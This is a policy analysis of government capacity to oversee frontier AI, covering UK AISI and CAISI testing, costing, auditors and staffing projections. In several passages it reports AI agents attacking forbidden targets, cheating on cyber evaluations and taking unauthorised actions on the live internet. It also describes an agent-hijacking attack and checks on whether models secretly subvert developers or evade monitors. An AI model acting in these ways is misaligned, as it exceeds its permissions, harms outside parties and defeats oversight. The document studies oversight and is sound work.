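OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models the other way round, and the company concluded that Astra was better aligned. In one test, researchers planted a forbidden target near the task and ran the models without the usual cyber safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the target in 59.6 per cent of cases, and Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged 34 times for more serious misbehaviour and Sol 73 times.

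Both sets of results can be correct, because a model may learn to avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another. But the difference between them is a good argument for outside testing. OpenAI's results alone would have suggested that Astra was more likely than Sol to stay within its task, but UK AISI found a setting where Astra completed forbidden attacks more than four times as often as Sol. OpenAI's system card included the institute's findings but not the comparison with Sol, which became public 25 days after the launch.

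### Whether findings changed a release

The public evidence that government tests have changed products is fairly good. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. Under some conditions, the attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says the collaboration improved its security.

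Early access had helped CAISI understand how the product worked, but it found these flaws later, while testing the released system. The case therefore shows that government testers can find faults a developer has missed, but it is not evidence that a finding delayed a launch.

Releases that a government test stopped or postponed are much harder to find. OpenAI had at least some of UK AISI's findings on Astra before the launch and released the model the same day it published them. It added a system that monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in public use, but it had built a similar one for internal use after the Hugging Face break-in, so the monitoring may have had nothing to do with UK AISI.

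It is also unclear whether government testing influenced the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI tested a version of the model before release, and OpenAI launched it with tighter cyber safeguards and required further security checks for broader access. UK AISI published its results about two weeks after the launch. OpenAI may have acted on them privately before they were published, but the public record does not establish this.

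The clearest case of a model held back is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI attributes that decision to its own safety standards and does not mention a government finding. The US government did delay GPT-5.6, but CAISI was only marginally involved in that decision, according to Transformer. There is no public evidence that a government test was the reason in either case.

The tests may still affect releases. A developer that postponed a launch by a week after a private warning would have little reason to announce it. Developers may also prepare more carefully when they know outsiders will examine a model. But if test results regularly decided whether models were released, there would probably be at least one well-documented example by now.

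### Limits of disclosure records

Knowing that a government body tested a model reveals very little about how good the test was. In the unusually detailed Zero Energy results, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it completed. But Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an error in the set-up had given both models more access to internal systems than the researchers intended. The models still had no passwords or other login credentials. The error could have made the task easier, but UK AISI thinks the models' true abilities probably exceed what it reported.

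A simple count of tested models doesn't distinguish flawed evaluations from sound ones, and flaws are common enough to matter. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, which can make a score overstate the model's ability. That month the institute also ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, and found that in ten runs an agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

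The rules for American tests are also hard to examine. The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments in June, so outsiders now depend largely on what developers include in their system cards. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. The cards don't show whether CAISI found nothing, tested for other risks, or reported faults that the developers did not publish.

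## What overseeing transformative AI would require

A US government body able to oversee AI systems that automate AI research would probably need around 250 people and $120 million a year, about eight times CAISI's working budget in fiscal 2026. It could need far fewer people if private auditors did most of the testing, and might need four times as many if automated research made AI progress much faster. These rough calculations start from IFP's 2026 costing for CAISI, the most detailed public costing of an easier task.

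### The Institute for Progress estimate

IFP estimated the cost of the work that the Trump administration assigned to CAISI in mid-2025, in its AI Action Plan and in the Commerce Secretary's announcement of the renamed centre. It consulted people at leading evaluation organisations, worked out the staff and other costs of each assignment, and compared the result with bodies such as UK AISI. A "limited" centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and an "equipped" centre, able to carry out every assignment, would cost $84 million.

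The equipped centre's work falls into four workstreams. The number of posts in each is our calculation, not IFP's. We divided each workstream's cost by $350,000, IFP's all-in cost of one employee, and assumed that the workstreams have only staff costs.

| Workstream | Annual cost | Implied posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bring frontier AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Develop evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
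| Monitor AI progress and run evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Share findings, shape international standards and work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 149 |

The $350,000 is $195,200, the top salary on the ordinary federal scale in Washington, multiplied by about 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST. IFP uses this figure for all staff, and acknowledges that it overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers.

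IFP then adds one support post for every six to ten technical posts, which brings staff costs to between $57 million and $61 million. Overheads of 10 per cent raise this to between $63 million and $67 million. Contracts and grants add 10 per cent of that sum and computing adds 8 per cent, for a total of $74 million to $79 million. IFP's own total is $84 million, which is $5 million to $10 million higher. IFP describes that figure as a minimum in its summary and a maximum in its appendix. Working backwards from it gives about 185 posts in all, and the same method gives about 57 for the limited centre.

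UK AISI's 2025/26 budget was slightly more than an equipped CAISI would cost, yet the institute still could not see how developers trained their top models. An equipped CAISI would be a large improvement for the United States, but there is little reason to expect it to learn more about developers than UK AISI does.

IFP's figure of $850 million for an American body funded at the same share of government spending as UK AISI looks too high. UK AISI's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of British public spending, which is roughly £1.3 trillion a year. The same share of US federal spending, roughly $7 trillion, would be about $350 million. IFP may have used a narrower measure of British spending or a larger budget for UK AISI.

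In mid-2025, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposed a more ambitious body, an enlarged CAISI with 80 to 150 technical staff, an annual budget of $67 million to $155 million and a set-up cost of $155 million to $275 million. The plan includes a computing facility that could withstand attacks by foreign states, because some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign intelligence service could steal from an ordinary network. The facility could be small, perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips, but construction would begin only a year or more into the programme.

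### What the harder task adds

IFP estimated the cost of the work that CAISI had in 2025. One assumption that looks doubtful is that evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates, so the engineers who built them can move on to other work. UK AISI's Zero Energy network took five months to build, and GPT-6 models have already beaten it. If AI research speeds up, tests will become outdated even faster, and the 70 posts for developing them will have to be permanent.

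IFP also assigns few people to general capability tests because industry already does them well. That is sensible for most purposes, but a government worried about automated AI research needs its own measure of how much of that research models can do, because what developers report affects how strictly the government treats them.

The larger omission is oversight of models while companies are using them internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access to it. A model that carries out AI research would do most of its work inside the company, perhaps for months before any release. To monitor it, a government would need regular records of what the model did and people who could interpret them.

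Officials would also have to review safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, with evidence for each step. An agreement of November 2026 between OpenAI and Apollo Research gives an idea of the work involved. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will place six people in the company for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, which involves four claims:

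- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

If the team works full time, this one assessment at one developer will take two person-years. Other arguments may take less time to assess, but a safety case for a model that can do AI research would also have to cover theft of the weights and misuse by employees.

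Investigating incidents takes computing power as well as people. The evaluation non-profit METR used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models in its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, according to the California Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. IFP's computing allowance for an equipped CAISI is about $5 million a year, which would cover 12 such investigations if the centre ran no other tests. OpenAI, the company under investigation, gave METR the credits for free, and METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. A government investigator would want to avoid both arrangements.

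Finally, governments would need to station their own staff at AI developers. They can ask an engineer about an odd result the same day and can notice when a company quietly drops a safety step. A permanent team of six at each of five developers would take 30 posts, plus cover for leave. Staff may start to identify with the company, so a government would have to rotate them, and each newcomer would need time to learn how the developer works.

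### How other regulators compare

Established American regulators are many times larger than anything proposed for CAISI. The staff numbers below are approximate 2024 figures from before the 2025 federal job cuts, so they are only a guide to scale.

| Regulator | Staff | Why the comparison is imperfect |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2,800 | Reactors change slowly, and some staff regulate medical and industrial radioactive material |
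| Federal Aviation Administration, safety branch | 7,000 to 8,000 | It oversees thousands of airlines, repair stations and aircraft designs, as well as pilots |
| Food and Drug Administration, drug centre | 5,000 to 6,000 | It covers thousands of products, and an approved drug keeps the same composition |
| Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (national banks) | 3,500 | It supervises about 1,000 banks, which keep their accounts in standard forms |

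AI has only a handful of frontier developers, so staff per supervised organisation is a fairer measure than total staff. The nuclear regulator has about 52 employees for each of the country's 54 nuclear power sites, and the bank regulator has between three and four for each bank. Overseeing five AI developers would take about 260 officials at the nuclear rate, or about 18 at the bank rate. The nuclear rate is probably the better guide because a single failure could do so much harm, but inspecting a developer with several thousand researchers and a new model every few months is very different from inspecting a power station.

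The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and bank examiners work inside the largest banks. Stationing officials at AI developers would therefore have precedent in American regulation.

AI oversight differs from nuclear oversight more in the maturity of its methods than in the number of companies involved. Nuclear operators regularly carry out extensive risk assessments using established techniques. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that AI risk management could easily take decades to mature through research alone, and recommends that companies adopt rough versions early and keep revising them. An AI regulator with 260 people would have to spend part of its time working out how to do its job, which nuclear inspectors rarely have to do.

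### Private auditors as a substitute

A government could avoid much of this growth by licensing private auditors to do the testing. Auditors can pay more than the federal scale allows, developers can cover the cost, and neither has to wait for Congress to pass a budget. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Each investment would average at least $200 million a year, more than twice the budget of IFP's equipped centre, though only part of it would go to evaluation.

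Transformer reports that a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have CAISI license and oversee private verification organisations. Developers would have to engage one, but would not have to follow its recommendations.

Illinois has gone furthest in law. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must also regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*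 (2026).

The Illinois audits check whether a developer's safety processes operate as it claims (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026). This is useful, but a company could pass by perfectly following a weak safety framework. Accounts also differ on what the state will receive. Hunton describes redacted reports, while National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the state will receive full reports and the public only redacted summaries. This matters because officials cannot check an auditor's reasoning if the evidence has been redacted.

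California regulates AI auditors. Under two laws of September 2026, auditors must register to sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws after 1 January 2029, and they may not review their own earlier work. They can also apply to become Independent Verification Organisations, a higher, voluntary status. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that developers do not have to commission audits, although having one may help a company sued over harm from its model. Days after the laws were enacted, the governor brought forward some of the deadlines and ordered a study of placing verifiers inside frontier developers. BSA, a software industry group, had called the scheme premature because California had no general requirement for AI audits.

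Neither state can assume that there will be enough competent auditors. The Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column, argues that Illinois's law relies on a profession that has not yet formed. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Private firms may hire faster than governments, but they draw on the same small pool of people and the same immature science. If AI automates AI research in 2027, the first mandatory audits in Illinois will come too late.

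### Embedded evaluators

The developers offered a quicker form of oversight in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to give a permanent team of outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

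If developers kept this promise in full, it would cover most of what IFP's costing leaves out, but the first arrangements fall short. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, within about two months of the pledge and far faster than any legislature has acted, but the agreements are for short pilots. Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators cannot see the company's internal messages, and that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The assessment by the non-profit Transluce lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

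Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, a part of Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has called for a rule against such commercial ties. Companies normally pay their own financial auditors, but those auditors can lose their licences, and regulators inspect their work.

Control over publication is also disputed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports. These limits would matter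 less if evaluators could give unredacted reports to a government, which is one reason to have a government body able to read them.

### What the state must still check itself

Private testing reduces the number of officials a government needs, but checking whether an auditor is competent is hard to delegate. The surest way to check is to repeat some of the auditor's tests. OpenAI's tests and UK AISI's ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders. If two rival auditors disagreed like this, a government without its own evaluators would have to guess which to believe.

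Aviation shows how delegating oversight to companies can go wrong. The Federal Aviation Administration lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft. This had worked for decades, but it depended on the agency having enough engineers to question what those employees told it. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Congress tightened the agency's control over the employees who do this work.

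Tests that use classified information about nuclear or biological weapons also need cleared staff and secure computers. A government need not employ all of these staff directly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the government would pay for the centres' work, although their staff would not be on CAISI's payroll.

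Investigating failures is the hardest task to leave to private firms. An auditor may have approved the practice that failed, and a developer can refuse to answer questions that its contract with the auditor doesn't cover. The government needs at least a small team that can demand records and interview staff, with enough computing power to examine the records independently.

### Three levels of requirement

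The three levels below apply to the United States. They use IFP's rates for salaries, support, overheads and contracts, and do not account for time saved by AI tools. The workload assumptions are illustrative.

| Level | Technical staff | All staff | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | About 70 | About 80 | $36 million |
| Middle | About 230 | 250 to 270 | $114 million to $121 million |
| High | About 920 | 1,010 to 1,070 | $458 million to $486 million, or over $800 million with much more computing |

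The low requirement is IFP's limited centre plus 20 technical staff to license private auditors, repeat some of their tests and investigate the worst incidents. It assumes that competent auditors exist in time, that developers give them deep access, that the government sees their full reports, and that AI progresses slowly enough to leave time to correct an auditor's mistakes. The president's fiscal 2027 request of $27 million or $28 million would pay for the limited centre but not for most of the extra staff.

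The middle requirement is the equipped centre plus 80 technical staff. Thirty work on site at five developers and monitor internal use, 30 review safety cases and 20 investigate incidents. Thirty reviewers are enough for three assessments a year at each developer, each as large as Apollo's. Private auditors still do routine testing, but the government can check any important claim without them. The cost is close to the $100 million a year that Representative Jay Obernolte thinks CAISI needs, according to FedScoop. The Federation of American Scientists' set-up estimate suggests that a secure computing facility would add a one-off cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

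The high requirement assumes that AI automates much of AI research, that new models and new dangers arrive four times as fast, and that the workload grows in proportion. The factor of four is arbitrary. Meeting this requirement would take about 920 technical staff, around nine times the minimum that UK AISI reports. IFP's allowance of 8 per cent for computing would probably be far too small, because evaluators would need to run large numbers of AI agents to keep up. If computing cost as much as staff and overheads together, the annual budget would rise to between $815 million and $865 million.

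The middle level is the most reasonable to plan for under short timelines. The low level depends on an audit profession that may not be ready before 2028, and the high level is based on a rate of progress that may never occur. A government that waited for clear signs of automated research before planning for the high level would be recruiting hundreds of specialists while models changed every few weeks. Starting early on the secure facility and the legal powers could reduce that risk at modest cost, since both take a long time to put in place and neither requires 920 evaluators.

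## Projecting capacity growth against AI timelines

If UK AISI keeps growing at the rate of the past two years, it will meet the middle requirement of 230 technical staff in about March 2028 and the high requirement of 920 in about April 2030. CAISI will meet neither, because its regular funding has not grown. Recent forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from 2027 to 2050, so UK AISI would reach these staffing levels too late under some forecasts and very early under others. Its projected growth also depends on money that the British government has not committed.

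### The formula and the doubling time

The projection assumes that capacity doubles at regular intervals:

capacity after t months = today's capacity × 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time in months. A body with 100 staff and a doubling time of 12 months would have 200 after one year and 400 after two. We use the number of technical staff as a proxy for capacity because UK AISI has published dated counts of them. The formula omits access to models and legal authority.

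Two dated counts are enough to calculate the doubling time, d. Multiply the number of months between them by ln 2, then divide by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the later count to the earlier one. UK AISI had over 30 technical staff in May 2024 and over 100 in March 2026. The gap is 22 months and the ratio is about 3.3, so d is 12.7 months. Because both counts are minimums, the true value could be anywhere from 9.5 to 16.2 months.

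The doubling time d also depends on the dates, and with these counts each month of error in either date changes d by a little over half a month. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, dates the figure of 30 only to "mid-2024", and a July date would shorten the doubling time to 11.5 months. A page on UK AISI's website could easily cause a much larger error, because it still gives "over 30 technical staff" beside news from February 2026. Treating that as a current count would give a doubling time of about three weeks.

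The later date is less certain. If the institute passed 100 in September 2025, d falls to 9.2 months, and if it did so in March 2025, d falls to 5.8 months. An earlier date would mean faster past growth, but growth would probably have slowed since, making the past rate a worse guide to the future.

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in each of three years, so its funding did not grow and has no doubling time.

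### When each body would reach the requirements

The projections below start on 1 December 2026, from 100 technical staff for UK AISI and $10 million a year for CAISI. The three American requirement levels are about 70, 230 and 920 technical staff, or $36 million, $118 million and $472 million a year (the upper two are midpoints of ranges). These levels are reasonable for Britain too, because testing a given model takes about as many people in either country. "Double past growth" means half the past doubling time.

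| Body and assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, past growth | Already met | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| UK AISI, double past growth | Already met | July 2027 | August 2028 |
| UK AISI, staff double once and then stay level | Already met | Never | Never |
| CAISI, past growth or double past growth | Never | Never | Never |
| CAISI, one increase to $27 million | Never | Never | Never |
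| CAISI, if it grew at UK AISI's past rate | November 2028 | September 2030 | October 2032 |
| CAISI, if it grew at twice that rate | November 2027 | October 2028 | November 2029 |

"Already met" refers to headcount alone. The low requirement also depends on competent private auditors, whom UK AISI cannot supply by hiring.

Doubling UK AISI's technical staff once would bring it to 200, 30 short of the middle level of 230. The £120 million that ministers promised in October 2026 might not pay for even that doubling. Spread over the four years of the existing plan, it would raise the annual budget by half, which would bring technical staff to about 150 if staff grew in proportion. Reaching 230 at the institute's present ratio of budget to technical staff would cost around £150 million a year.

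Doubling CAISI's growth rate makes no difference because the rate is zero. The president's request for fiscal 2027, which the think tank IFP puts at $27 million, would not meet the low requirement. IFP urges the administration to propose about $84 million for fiscal 2028, which would comfortably cover the low level but fall about $30 million short of the middle one. The last two rows are hypothetical. Even if CAISI grew at UK AISI's past rate, it would reach the middle level two and a half years after UK AISI because it starts from a much lower level.

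### What the forecasts predict

Published forecasts differ partly because they concern different events. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "automated coder", which an AI company has when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, the group clarified that its forecasts assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not be proved wrong if a government slowed development.

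The group changed its view sharply in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that its progress was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

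The AI Futures forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research, in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz quotes Lifland as saying that his median forecast had been around 2030. Mowshowitz puts the chance of it happening in 2027 at somewhat under half. Mother Jones notes that the most extreme near-term warnings are outliers even among people who worry about AI takeover.

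Other forecasts are slower or harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, but a company's target is not a median forecast. In July 2026, the forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist considered 80 per cent likely.

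| Forecast or target | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | A company would sooner lose its software engineers than its coding AI | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 |
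| OpenAI, September 2026 | AI carries out larger research projects by itself | Target of March 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a conversation test, a reading test and a school maths exam, and masters a video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test and expert exams, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, spring 2026 | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

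The 2050 date is a poor deadline for oversight. AI that could automate AI research would probably arrive before AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and teacher, because developers work hardest on coding and their own research. Even if the panel's median is right, governments could need the middle level of capacity in the early 2030s.

If UK AISI kept growing at its past rate, it would meet the middle requirement just in time for OpenAI's target and Kokotajlo's April median, but too late for the November forecast, which only the doubled rate would meet. At the past rate, it would meet the high requirement shortly before Lifland's April median, which concerns coding rather than the whole of AI research. Lifland's November revision moved one date by about three years, while doubling the institute's growth rate would let it meet the high requirement only 20 months sooner.

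### Staff growth and the length of AI tasks

Commentators often measure AI progress by METR's time horizon, which is how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI completes 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland put the current doubling time at 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Faisal (2026) reports a newer figure of 3.6 months in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

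Task length and staff numbers measure different things, so comparing their growth does not show how far oversight would fall behind AI. At a four-month doubling time, task length grows 64-fold in two years. UK AISI's staff, at its doubling time of 12.7 months, would grow less than fourfold. The first increase is about 17 times the second.

An AI that can do tasks 64 times as long does not need 64 times as many evaluators, so the comparison is misleading. The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and an AI agent usually finishes the same task several times faster than a person. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation involves about 1,000 runs, which could in theory finish within a day, but repairs, restarts and checks for cheating typically stretch it to at least one or two weeks. The measured horizon rose about 180-fold between GPT-4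 and Claude Opus 4.6, from 4 minutes to 12 hours, but most of the evaluation work does not depend on how long a person would need for the tasks.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not raise difficulty by a consistent amount either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. An AI's time horizon could therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A doubling of task length may require new tests at some lengths but hardly any at others.

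METR's trend may also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the forecasts with OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than METR's trend predicts. These data come from one company over a few months, but they concern actual work, which METR's tidy, automatically scored tasks only partly represent.

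### Why the need may still rise

The simplest reason is the number of models. If each evaluation takes a team two weeks, doubling the number of releases doubles the team-weeks needed. METR cannot keep up with releases. In May 2026 it listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a published time horizon, and it cites limited capacity as one reason for such gaps.

Some testing work grows in proportion to task length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks so that it knows how long they take. Three attempts at each of 30 one-hour tasks take 90 hours. If each task took a 40-hour week, the same number of attempts would take 3,600 hours, about two years of one person's work. A government body needs these human timings, or something like them, to judge how much of a researcher's job a model could take over, but not to test whether a model can break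 into a network.

Evaluators also have to replace tests that have become too easy for models. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. Estimating a horizon requires some tasks that the model fails, and only 31 of METR's 228 tasks took people eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). Once a model solves most of those, the results give little idea of its upper limit. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

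Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans makes this worse. In March, METR calculated that correcting for it might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 per cent, but could not rule out a cut of 60 per cent or none. A later re-analysis, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tried, but that a plausible systematic error would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The speed of progress is therefore better established than the level of capability any model has reached, which a regulator needs to know if its rules apply above a fixed level.

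METR dealt with part of the problem in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a new set of tests, which includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The best models can now complete tasks about a working week long, so the 16-hour warning applies to the older set. Models also tried to design new evaluations, but METR's staff judged none of them useful, so people still have to write the harder tests, however much time AI tools save elsewhere.

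### From a funding decision to a working evaluator

UK AISI's past growth already reflects ordinary hiring delays, so adding them to the trend would count them twice. These delays matter when a government decides to expand its oversight capacity faster than before, because it has to wait for funding, then hire staff and give them time to learn the work.

A comparable British unit shows how slowly posts can fill after ministers approve them. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence, which builds AI tools for government, started with 30 staff in November 2023 and had approval for 70. *AI unit grows to more than 40 staff after move to DSIT* (Trendall, 2024) reports that it had 43 by September 2024. At that pace, filling the remaining 27 posts would have taken until about mid-2026.

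Reorganising departments can add to the delay. When the British government broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology in 2026, Lionel Tarassenko told the House of Lords that such a change takes 12 months, Computer Weekly reports. He said this was equivalent to three generations of frontier models and asked ministers to ensure that the AI Security Institute kept up its momentum.

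The example below follows one new post at CAISI, starting on 1 February 2027, when the administration asks Congress for more money for fiscal 2028. That fiscal year starts in October 2027, but the example assumes that Congress passes the budget in January 2028, since it passed the fiscal 2026 budget in January too. The other three durations are assumptions.

| Step | Months | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
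| Congress provides the money | 12 | End of January 2028 |
| CAISI advertises, interviews and waits out the recruit's notice period | 5 | End of June 2028 |
| The recruit obtains a security clearance | 6 | End of December 2028 |
| The recruit learns to run the centre's classified tests | 3 | End of March 2029 |

Filling the post with a working evaluator takes 26 months. The evaluator would be in place a year after OpenAI's target for an automated researcher and about nine months after Kokotajlo's April median for an automated coder. Nearly half of that time goes to the budget process, which a higher salary would not shorten.

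The Commerce Department has quicker ways to find money. IFP estimates that about 70 per cent of the roughly $1.1 billion in NIST's main research account is flexible. The department also has a fund for one-off expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. If officials moved money within two months and the new evaluator trained on unclassified tests while waiting for clearance, the evaluator could start useful work after ten months, at the end of November 2027. Classified work would begin about three months later. But one-off money is poorly suited to permanent posts, and Congress would still have to fund the salaries in later years.

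The delay sets back a body less if it is already growing. Suppose the British government decided in December 2026 to double UK AISI's growth rate and the first extra recruits became productive after ten months. The institute would keep growing at its old rate, half the new one, in the meantime, so the delay would set it back only five months. It would reach the middle level in December 2027 instead of July 2027, and the high level in January 2029 instead of August 2028. CAISI is not growing, so the same delay would set it back the full ten months.

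### The assumptions that matter most

The choice of forecast has the largest effect, since the dates above are more than 20 years apart. For UK AISI, the choice of requirement has the next largest, because reaching the high level instead of the middle one would take 25 months longer at past growth. The imprecise headcounts matter less for the middle level, which UK AISI would reach between May 2027 and July 2028, depending on what "over 30" and "over 100" mean.

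The shape of the growth curve is a bigger problem, because any two headcounts fit steady doubling and a straight line equally well. UK AISI's growth from 30 to 100 could equally be a net gain of 3.2 people a month. At that pace it would reach 230 in the spring of 2030 and 920 in 2048. A straight line is arguably the more natural assumption for a body with a fixed recruitment team and a planned budget. Steady doubling requires each year's intake to be twice the last, and the final doubling before the high requirement of 920 would mean adding 460 specialists in about a year.

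The staffing trend is still unreliable with a third count added. Between June 2023 and February 2024 the British team grew from one researcher to 23, doubling in less than two months on average. At that rate, the institute would have had roughly 400,000 researchers by March 2026. Growth from a very small base nearly always slows, and three data points are too few to show where it will settle. METR's trend is firmer because it draws on dozens of models, each tested on many tasks. Dated quarterly headcounts from UK AISI, with vacancies and departures listed separately, would show within a year or so whether its staff were still doubling.

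## The argument that a crisis would bring rapid growth

Projections from past headcounts leave out sudden jumps. People who expect a surge think a warning shot (a visible AI incident that causes limited harm and reveals a larger danger) would set one off. Their argument has five premises:

1. A serious AI incident happens before the worst outcomes.
2. People notice it and can tell that AI caused it.
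3. Officials conclude that the state needs more technical capacity.
4. Money and authority follow within months.
5. The money and authority produce working competence before society needs it.

### Why policy changes in bursts

Political scientists have long argued that policy changes in bursts. John Kingdon gave the best-known account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people working on US health and transport policy. He described three largely independent "streams": problems attract attention, specialists develop solutions, and the political mood changes. A policy window opens when a pressing problem, a workable solution and willing politicians coincide. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that many windows open but most close before anyone can use them.

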